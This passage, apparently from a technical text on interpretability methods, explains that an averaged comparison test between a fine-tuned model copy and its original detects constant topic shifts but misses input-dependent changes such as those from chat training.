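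Finding no difference on this test is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Chat training transforms how a model responds, but the test hardly detects it because averaging over thousands of texts removes any change that depends on the input. The test is better at finding a constant shift in a copy towards the subject of its training data. For example, a researcher who fine-tunes a model only on Python code and then studies it as a proxy should check for this shift before attributing a feature about programming to the original.
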